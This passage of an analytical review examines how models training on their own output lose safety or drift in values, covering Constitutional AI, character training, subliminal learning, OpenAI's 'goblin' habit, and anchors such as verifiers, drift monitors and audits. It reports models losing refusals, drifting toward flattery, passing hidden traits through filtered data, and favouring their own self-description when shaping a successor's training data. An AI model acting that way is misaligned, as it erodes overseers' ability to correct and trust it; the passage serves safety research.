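Earlier work cited by Shao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning of any kind can make a model less safe, so a drop in safety after training on self-set tasks may not be due to the self-generated data. To isolate the effect of self-set tasks, experimenters would have to train the same starting model, by the same method and for the same number of steps, on coding tasks that people wrote. If safety fell just as far, it would not matter who wrote the tasks. Another run could use only tasks that the model wrote before training began, to show whether continually renewing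 them makes safety fall further. Neither study reports either kind of run.

Shao and colleagues ran a related comparison with the 7B coding model. They used SFT to train a fresh copy of the starting model on the correct solutions from self-play. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.3 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent after self-play. They looked through the self-generated data and found only harmless coding tasks. They suggest that the pressure of optimisation, rather than bad data, may be the main cause.

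The comparison is good evidence that the full loop isn't necessary for the damage, since training a model simply to imitate the loop's output did more harm. Self-generated data could still be the cause, because both runs used it. Searching the data for harmful content wouldn't rule this out, since in the owl experiments a trait passed through sequences of numbers that looked harmless. The two runs may also have changed the weights by different amounts, in which case the result is weak evidence about the training methods themselves.

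Much of the missing evidence could be gathered without new training. The Absolute Zero paper lists models that other teams trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model, using reinforcement learning on tasks chosen by people. One used 57,000 examples and another 8,500. Anyone could run the same safety benchmarks on them. The comparison would be rough, because the training methods and lengths differ, but a similar decline in safety scores would make it hard to attribute the decline to self-play.

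An experiment by Liu and colleagues also supports forgetting as the explanation. They identified the under 2 per cent of a model's internal features that contributed most to refusals, and penalised changes in the activity of those features during self-training. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model then refused 98.5 per cent of harmful requests and scored 64.6 on ability, compared with 64.7 without the penalty. The model could evidently gain nearly the same ability without losing its refusals, which counts against the paper's suggestion that there is a fundamental tension between ability and safety.

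Shao and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by using DPO to train the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. This raised its HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent, still short of the original 64.0. A quick recovery would suggest that the safety behaviour had been suppressed rather than erased. But they don't report the effect of the same training on the original model, which might have gained just as much.

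Self-play can also train safety directly. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a model learns by attacking and defending itself, and the training returns to attacks that it previously handled badly. If forgetting is the problem, this repetition is a sensible remedy because it keeps exercising the behaviour that developers want to preserve. However, the method loses the main advantage of Absolute Zero, because no program can determine whether an answer is harmful as conclusively as Python can determine what a program outputs.

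## Models that write their own alignment training data

No program can check whether an answer is honest or kind, so developers who want to train such values need another way to judge answers. They can write down the values they want and have a model use that text to write and grade the training data. They rely on the text to keep the data close to what they intended.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started from a model they had trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm.

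In the first stage, this model revises its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replies that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. They can repeat the critique and revision several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a list they call the constitution. Finally, they use the revised answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a model that is not yet an assistant.

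In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model on the combined data, and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human harmlessness labels that developers normally collect. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, whereas the researchers told those in this comparison to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

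Bai and colleagues ran this process only once, and people chose the principles, wrote the harmful prompts and supplied the labels for helpfulness. But they describe the second stage as distilling the model's "interpretations" of the principles, so a model decides what the constitution's fixed wording means in each case. They also warn that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and that it depends on the supervising model remaining aligned.

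### From ten principles to a long document

According to Anthropic's 2023 web page *Claude's Constitution*, the company trained Claude with both stages. In 2024 it described a variant for personality, called character training. Claude writes user messages relevant to a trait, writes several answers to each message that fit the trait, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit. A preference model then learns from the rankings.

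Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of the company's reasons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude writes material that helps later models understand the constitution, and conversations in which it might be relevant. Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for feedback on the text, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The models may therefore have influenced the constitution as well as the training data, though the author list doesn't show how much.

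Anthropic prefers explanations to rules, although explanations leave more to a model's interpretation, because a rule can teach the wrong lesson. Askell and colleagues give the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions. Claude might generalise that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. They believe even narrow training often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. If so, a small error in model-written data could affect behaviour well beyond the subject of that data.

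### An open version of character training

Companies do not publish the full details of character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The personas include humorous, sycophantic, "loving" and deliberately misaligned ones, and one called "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first.

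Training starts with distillation. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers prompts in character, while the student, the model being trained, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student using the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's own as rejected.

The student next writes training data about itself. In self-reflection, it responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. In self-interaction, it generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations, playing both speakers in the same persona. The researchers then train the student on all 12,000 transcripts by SFT.

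Maiya and colleagues want the model to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", which wasn't in the constitution but went into the training data. This invented acronym is harmless, but a model could add an opinion or a priority in the same way, and the developers would have to read the transcripts to find out.

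To test how robust the models' personas were, the researchers had the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier then predicted the persona from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Distillation only | With self-written data added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
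| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

One round of training on their own writing made the models keep to their personas more consistently. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, SFT on a model's own answers usually left a trait unchanged or weakened it. The prompts may explain the difference. Roe and colleagues asked for everyday advice, while nearly every transcript here is about the model's character or comes from a conversation between two copies of it. The extra training could also have helped no matter who wrote the transcripts. Training another copy on the same number of transcripts from the teacher would separate these explanations. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the source of the data in later work.

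They also measured which traits a model prefers. They offered it two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to adopt one without naming it, and had GLM 4.5 Air guess the choice from the answer. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it rose to 0.87. Preference for opposing traits also declined, although the constitutions described only the desired ones.

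The three models might have converged on what the constitution means or on GLM's interpretation of it, since GLM was the teacher for all three and also the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the results circular. A helpful test would be to train two copies of Llama on the same constitution with different teachers. If their rankings differed, the teachers' interpretations would be the likely cause.

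Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduced scores on standard tests, but their figures include an exception. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one, even though one of these personas was meant to tell hard truths. Both drops are about four times the margin expected from chance in the choice of questions. The experiment stopped after one round, so it doesn't show whether more rounds would strengthen the personas or the side effects.

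### How a quirk could become entrenched

If a constitution calls for caring answers and the model treats agreeing with people as part of caring, it will tend to write agreeable answers and rank the most agreeable ones highest. Ranking can't remove the agreement if every candidate agrees with the user. Self-critique may not help either, because the model would have to identify agreement as a fault before it could correct it.

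Human raters would also sometimes misread a word such as "caring", but not all in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons depend on whether agreement counts as caring, and 55 per cent of people think it does. Many raters working separately would favour the agreeable answer about 550 times. A model that always counts agreement as caring would favour it all 1,000 times. Any self-preference bias in the model would add to the effect.

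The constitution offers some protection against drift because each new model learns from the same text. If training on that text corrects part of the error each model inherits, the error should level off instead of growing without limit. If the models also help revise the text, the text could drift too.

A model that selects its successor's training data might pass on its traits more directly. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its whole family of models. They then described to each model a situation in which it controlled a successor's training data. The data contained six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different self-description, and the model could leave them equal or raise one to half the total. Trained models raised the group that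 matched their own self-description in 67 to 88 per cent of responses.

Models without this training also increased one of the groups 67 per cent of the time, so they did not strongly tend to leave the data alone. Hao and Ho conclude that the trained models were trying to continue themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to treat one description as true chose the examples it would classify as accurate. Under either explanation, the model's self-description would make up half of its successor's data. The results are weak evidence of what a model would do with real control over training data, because the models were trained only once and answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations.

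### A habit that spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This unplanned habit grew over several releases and entered model-written training data. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose again by a larger amount with GPT-5.4.

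The habit was concentrated in responses to users who had selected an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in others. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the personality's playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets the company checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

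The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes goblins more frequent, some of the model's answers become SFT data, and training on that data strengthens the habit. Its researchers found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and the wider investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

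OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's European filing implies that GPT-5.5 inherited no weights from an earlier model. If so, the habit came through the training data or the rewards. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so both may have contributed.

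OpenAI does not estimate how much the reuse of model answers added to the habit. It could measure this by training two copies of a model with the same rewards and removing the creature words from the SFT data of only one. Without such a comparison, the case shows that a self-training loop can pass on a habit, but not that the loop would have strengthened it without the faulty reward.

The goblins were also unusually easy to find and remove. Users and employees noticed them, although OpenAI writes that the habit did not show up as a drop in test scores. The company then removed the reward, filtered the creature words out of its training data and added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool. Overconfidence and flattery would be harder to filter out because no list of words would identify them as reliably.

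### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can fail even when the text contains nothing suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Vo and colleagues extended this design to ten rounds in their owl experiments.

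The filter failed because it looked for words, but the information was in the choice of digits. A teacher told to love cats favours slightly different numbers than a teacher without that instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group found the trait depends on the positions in a sequence where the teacher and the student would predict different digits. When that group left those positions out of training, the effect disappeared.

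Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and the student came from the same pretrained model. The likely reason is that a preference for cats and a preference for certain numbers depend partly on the same weights in that model, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also shifts it toward preferring cats. The same numbers would not have this link to cats in a model with different weights.

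Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how the student learns. Their experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of weights W₀, the corrected weights are

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where B and A are thin grids, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r is the width of B and the height of A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain about 65,500, or 0.4 per cent as many.

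The researchers varied the LoRA rank and found that the trait passed most strongly at intermediate values. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and the preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

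The result also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the model that had mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers mentioned them in only 13 per cent after the researchers removed the prompt it had trained with. Switching off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" in that prompt largely removed the effect for other animals. Similarly, the last models in the owl chains stopped mentioning owls when the experimenters removed the system prompt.

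These experiments make subliminal learning look fragile in small open models. Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it still matters, because many developers use LoRA. Maiya and colleagues, for example, used it at rank 64 to train models on their own transcripts. Nief and colleagues also cannot explain why Cloud and colleagues saw strong, consistent effects when they fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

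A newer experiment suggests that opinions can also pass between unrelated models, at least through richer data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B teachers to answer survey questions like members of one of two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic. Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models learned only from those answers, yet on average the students of opposed teachers came to differ in their opinions in the same direction as their teachers. This held for all three kinds of student and all three tests.

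The experiment doesn't directly contradict Cloud's finding about shared origins, because worked solutions to arithmetic problems carry far more of a teacher's style than filtered digits do, and some general-knowledge questions touch on morals and politics. Liu and colleagues repeated another of their experiments with all the weights free to change, but that one was about how training exaggerates opinions, so this transfer could still depend on LoRA.

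If shared origins matter, the risk should be greatest when an intermediate version of a model writes data for the next stage of its own training. It should be lower when a model writes data for a later release that starts from new weights.

### Which stage sets a model's values

A quirk in model-written data should do the most harm in the stage of training that most influences values, which *Value Drifts* suggests is SFT. The study trained each model on one of two popular data sets, WildChat or Alpaca. Training on WildChat raised the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only one point, but raised the probability of an answer in favour of immigration by 15.

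Language models wrote the answers in both data sets. The WildChat answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the experimenters think the new models learned their neutrality from it. This involved no hidden signal, and it happened even though the data had not been collected to teach opinions.

Preference training afterwards usually changed the model's positions less, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard data sets express similar values. Some changes were still sizeable, such as a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change with one method. Preference training also reshaped the model's positions when the experimenters built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values.

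That condition matters for constitutional methods, which deliberately produce pairs that differ in values. In *Open Character Training*, every chosen answer expresses the persona and every rejected answer lacks it. Preference training on such pairs should therefore strongly affect values, including any that the writer has misread.

Liu and colleagues compared the stages more systematically by mixing the two groups' answers in eleven proportions and training models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards than the rest. On questions covered in training, all the methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned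 before answering.

This kind of exaggeration could compound in a self-training loop, much as a judge's slight bias does, but Liu and colleagues trained only on fixed data and did not test this.

The results on repairing a model are more discouraging. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed an existing political preference, however strong. But DPO on a balanced mixture left the preference almost unchanged, and removing a strong one required a clear majority of opposing answers. For some models, no mixture removed the preference once training included GRPO.

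Corrected preferences were also less stable. After three stages of training, the researchers fine-tuned models on the opposing party's answers. Models that had leaned Democratic from the start switched on 28 per cent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had started out Republican and become Democratic switched back on 83 per cent. The two kinds of model had similar scores before this test, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the difference. If the same is true of other values, a model-written quirk that enters during SFT could return after later training seems to have removed it.

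### What outsiders cannot see

The experiments suggest that, to judge the risk in a commercial model, outsiders would need to know whether the model that writes the data shares its starting weights with the model that learns from it, whether the developer uses LoRA, and how often people check the model's rankings against their own. The companies' accounts of the goblins and of Claude's constitution include none of these details.

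Anthropic promises to report, for example in its system cards, where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. A report on one release doesn't show whether the same tendency was weaker in the previous one. Outsiders could look for a trend by asking successive public models the same questions, but they couldn't tell what caused it, because a company may change its rewards, human data and constitution between releases, as well as the share of data its models write. OpenAI could trace the goblins because its researchers could search the training data and compare the rewards for individual answers.

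## What keeps a self-training loop in place

OpenAI removed the goblins only after people noticed them. An anchor is an input or constraint from outside the loop that counteracts drift, ideally before anyone notices a problem. Each anchor constrains something different, such as the data, the weights or the standard of judgement, and a value can still drift through whatever the anchor doesn't constrain.

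### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) points out that many studies of model collapse discard the old data every round and train the next model only on new output. Commercial training sets, however, have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably contain both human and generated text. The paper therefore compares discarding the old data each round with keeping it and adding the new output.

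Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and the researchers then trained a new model either on that collection alone (replacement) or on the original stories plus everything generated so far (accumulation). Error on held-out stories rose over the rounds with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. The larger training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data each round with purely generated sets as large as the accumulated ones.

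Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds in a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for generated faces, where the error kept rising slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the original data in the language experiment weren't written by humans. A fixed set of outside text kept the loop from drifting, and the loop would presumably have stayed just as close to that text if the text had been biased.

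The researchers also proved a bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each round, the current model relabels the same T examples, with random noise of variance σ². After n rounds, the expected test error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

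When developers add each round's outputs to the existing data, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data in round i. Its random error therefore moves the fit only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error, so the total stays bounded however many rounds they run. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 1.6 times its first-round value, compared with 100 times if each new batch replaces the earlier data. If the replacement batches grow each round, it is 5.2 times the first-round value and still growing.

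The bound depends on the errors being random. A judge's bias is systematic, but accumulating data slows its effect too. Suppose developers keep the original answers, 10 per cent of them flattering, and each round add an equally large batch chosen by the judge that picks the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time when two answers differ. The share of flattering answers reaches 12 per cent after ten rounds and 13 per cent after 40, compared with 23 and 86 per cent when each batch replaces the last. When data accumulates, the share keeps rising but takes 1,000 rounds to reach about 17.5 per cent.

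This protection requires more computation. Ten rounds of accumulation mean training on 55 batches in total instead of ten, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also notes that growing synthetic data sets require more computation. Accumulation also slows changes that developers want. If they were using the judge to reduce flattery, the old answers would slow that change too.

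### The dispute over accumulation

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*, finding that even 1 per cent synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, disputes the view that any synthetic data causes critical degradation, and stresses the difference between replacing real data with synthetic data and accumulating both.

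Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse when error grows without limit over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse when more data no longer helps. *Model non-collapse* (2025) says researchers have no agreed definition. The two groups also study different situations. According to *When Models Don't Collapse*, Dohmatob's analysis has no repeated rounds and assumes that some labels come from a source that differs from the real one. For value drift, that assumption is often more realistic, because a model with a consistent lean is such a source. Collecting more of the same mixture would not remove the lean.

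Barzilai and Shamir object more directly in *When Models Don't Collapse*, because they accept the accumulating set-up and examine its assumptions. They prove that accumulating data prevents collapse for a broad class of models if the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, every model can produce the same set of outputs, and the data distinguish clearly between nearby models. The number of samples per round then needs to grow only slightly with the number of rounds. Without such conditions, accumulation can fail. Some model families can collapse after one round, and Barzilai and Shamir also construct a single family that eventually collapses however large the samples are. The number of rounds before that family collapses can grow arbitrarily slowly with sample size.

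They think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. That seems reasonable for the condition that a network's probabilities vary smoothly, but their proof also assumes that each model finds a suitable best fit to all the data. Developers often stop training before that point, and a continual loop might give recent data much more influence than its share of the total.

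Large-scale evidence from a single round of training suggests that the kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation from mixing rephrased text with natural text, but textbook-style synthetic text often reduced performance, even when most of the mixture was natural. Rephrasing keeps much of the human content, so it may slightly limit drift by itself.

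Accumulation also limits how much variety a model can lose. Turgeman and Tirer show that, in their Gaussian model, the average loss of variance never exceeds twice the loss in the first fit. With 100 original scores, at least 98 per cent of the variance remains on average, however many rounds follow. New human data can help more, because it can correct errors as well as dilute them. But *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* found that it doesn't remove a systematic error that recurs in every round.

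### Restarts and reference models

A restart returns the weights to their original state, and it mostly stopped planted traits from growing under DPO. The developer loses any improvement that isn't in the data. A restart also doesn't remove flaws in the original model or drift that the data carry into the next round.

A reference-model penalty, like the one behind DPO, is a softer constraint because it lets the weights change. The best model after one round is the reference reweighted by reward:

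$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If developers then make π₁ the new reference and repeat with the same rewards, the reweighting applies again. After T rounds,

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model is updated to the latest model after each round, T rounds with a penalty of strength β restrain drift only as much as a single round with strength β/T. Suppose the reward for flattery is large enough to multiply the ratio of flattering to frank answers by 1.65 each round. Flattery rises from 10 to 15 per cent of answers in the first round, then to 58 per cent after five rounds and 94 per cent after ten, although no single round exceeds what the penalty allows. If the reference stays frozen at the original model, the model that is optimal under the reward and penalty together gives 15 per cent flattering answers in every round.

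Even a frozen reference model may not prevent drift under plain DPO. If the flattering answer is labelled as better in every pair, DPO always rewards a further shift towards flattery. The penalty for moving away from the reference limits drift more reliably when the labels are mixed or when the penalty is a separate term in the training objective.

The penalty also does little to limit rare behaviour. It typically limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average change in log-probability across the model's answers. If nothing else changes, raising dangerous advice from 1 to 10 in every 10,000 answers adds about 0.0014 to this divergence, while raising flattery from 10 to 15 per cent of answers adds about 0.012.

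The planted-trait experiments don't show how much a frozen reference would help by itself, because the restarted runs reset both the weights and the reference to the original model. Running a continual loop with the original model as a frozen reference would separate the two effects.

### Filtering by a judge that doesn't change

Developers can also fix the standard that decides which answers enter the training set. In Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Model Collapse*, the judge, which they call a verifier, can be wrong quite often and still be useful. Suppose a share p of a model's labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. In their simplified classification task, with unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

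$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones can therefore cope with an error rate of up to 75 per cent before filtering. Above that rate, the model learns the opposite of the truth.

A judge's average accuracy can be misleading when it comes to values. A judge might be right about most answers but always prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. On questions where the two differ, it keeps the wrong answers and discards the right ones, so no amount of data would correct the result.

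Feng and colleagues tested filtering over one round. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix. At least one of its 50 candidate answers was accurate for 60 per cent of problems, but its top-ranked answer was accurate for only 19 per cent. A new network trained on ten million unfiltered answers performed worse than the original. When a program kept only the accurate answers, the new network's accuracy nearly doubled.

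Their second experiment shows that a stronger, separate judge is not always better. Llama-2-7B summarised news articles, and either the same model or a fine-tuned Llama-3 chose which summaries to keep by picking the ones it found most predictable. Llama-3 wrote better summaries but chose about as badly as random selection, while Llama-2's own choices produced a better model than the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to Llama-2 choosing examples that were easy for it to learn, from a larger set of articles than it had trained on. Ease of learning has little to do with good values, so the result is not evidence that self-judgement keeps a model from drifting towards flattery.

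### When the verifier is biased

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed such filtering over many rounds. In their regression model, θ* is the true set of coefficients and θ_c is what the verifier believes them to be. The verifier accepts an example only if its label is close enough to what θ_c predicts. They prove that the fitted coefficients after k rounds, θ_k, satisfy

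$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling error}, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges to θ_c, the point the verifier pulls it towards, even if the true value is different. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point. Without a verifier, larger samples can limit the accumulated error, but nothing pulls the model towards any particular point.

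A biased verifier can therefore look excellent at first. Suppose users want a bluntness of 50, the model starts at 40, and the verifier scores answers highest at 55. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 55, the model's bluntness is almost exactly 50 after five rounds. It is above 53 after ten and eventually settles at 55. A developer who tested the model after round five would conclude that the verifier worked perfectly.

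In a 60-round simulation by Yi and colleagues, the estimates converged on the biased verifier's belief. They also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the outputs rated most realistic by a verifier network, which was trained on up to 60,000 real digits. With the best verifier, the generator's digits went from blurred to sharp. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 digits. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

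The experimenters kept the top 10 per cent of images for each digit separately, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to generate would have dominated. The verifier did not keep the digits balanced, so this fixed quota was needed as a second anchor. Even with the quota, the verifier tended to reject unusual examples, which limited variety.

In a text experiment, researchers retrained a model with 135 million parameters on its own best news summaries for 15 rounds. Scores rose and then levelled off with filtering, but fluctuated around the starting level without it. The filter ranked summaries by how many words they shared with human-written ones, so human judgement entered every round.

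In theory, a verifier that accepts any answer close enough to its standard pulls a trait towards that standard, whereas a judge that always picks the more flattering of two answers keeps pushing flattery towards its maximum. Asking a judge whether an answer is acceptably frank may therefore make it a safer anchor than asking which of two answers is better. Yi's theorem still depends on a fixed verifier. If the newest model serves as the verifier each round, θ_c can move too, and *CREAM*'s check for agreement between successive judges would not detect a bias they share.

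### Programs and written constitutions

A program that checks answers is a judge that stays fixed during training. It makes few mistakes within its domain and, once written, takes little compute to run. But it does not detect changes outside that domain, such as the drop in refusals during self-play on code.

A fixed constitution covers much more, including honesty and kindness, and is easy to reuse. However, successive models could interpret the same wording differently. One-round experiments can't show such a shift, but developers could measure it by having each round's model grade the same few hundred borderline answers against the constitution.

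### A drift monitor for self-improvement

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a model for drift and stops the loop if the model drifts too far. Qwen3-8B attempted 189 tasks, split equally between coding, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. In each cycle, the system scores the answer and writes a prompt asking the model to improve it. The paper calls the result an improved model but describes no training of its weights, so the loop works only through prompting.

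Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

The semantic part compares embeddings of the two answers, and the distributional part compares the spread of recent embeddings with the initial spread. The structural part tracks features such as length and lists, and the lexical part tracks word frequencies. People labelled examples of drift in a small calibration set, and the researchers chose the weights and alarm threshold to match those labels. The threshold was 0.44 for all three kinds of task. A run also stops if the answer breaks every constraint, if the system predicts a loss of quality, if improvement stalls for three cycles, or after about 20 cycles.

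| Task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

All the averages are below 0.44, but the tasks vary a lot. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 0.12, about a fifth of the tasks would be above the threshold. More importantly, the researchers didn't run the loop without the monitor, so the experiment can't show that the monitor reduced drift. They expect that drift would have been worse without it. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent. The count beside the 27.5 per cent figure is 173 of 189, which is 91.5 per cent.

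The index measures changes in text, which may or may not reflect changes in values. Correcting a wrong proof and adding an explanation would raise it, but changing "don't stop your medication" to "stop your medication" might barely affect it. The semantic part contributes at most 0.38, which is too little to trigger the alarm alone, although a large change in meaning would probably raise the distributional part too. The separate constraint checks come closer to measuring values. They found 170 violations, all on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims, but the average index for those tasks still stayed below the threshold.

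Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't detect a flaw the first model already had, and they describe their framework as necessary but insufficient. They are right to measure change from the first model rather than the previous one, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

### What human audits can detect

Comparing the latest model with the original also makes human audits much more practical. Under the judge with a 55 per cent lean, flattery rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent in the first round. Reviewers would need to read about 18,000 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level. After ten rounds flattery is at 23 per cent, and about 130 answers from each of the first and latest models would be enough. An audit that only compares neighbouring rounds could miss drift that is obvious when the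 latest model is compared with the original.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend human review every 10 to 20 cycles, which seems inconsistent with their suggestion that developers stop after five to seven. They also advise saving every version, which developers would need in order to undo any drift an audit finds. Human review is imperfect too, since reviewers may like the change, or may get used to it if they see only recent models. Blind comparison with a fixed set of old answers would help with the second problem.

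### The anchors compared

The table counts only experiments that ran for several rounds. If an anchor has no such experiment, it may still work.

| Anchor | What it holds fixed | Drift it has limited in a test | Drift still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or other outside data | Part of the training set | Rising error in small language models; GPT-2's political lean, when the added articles were balanced | Loss of values that developers instilled by preference training |
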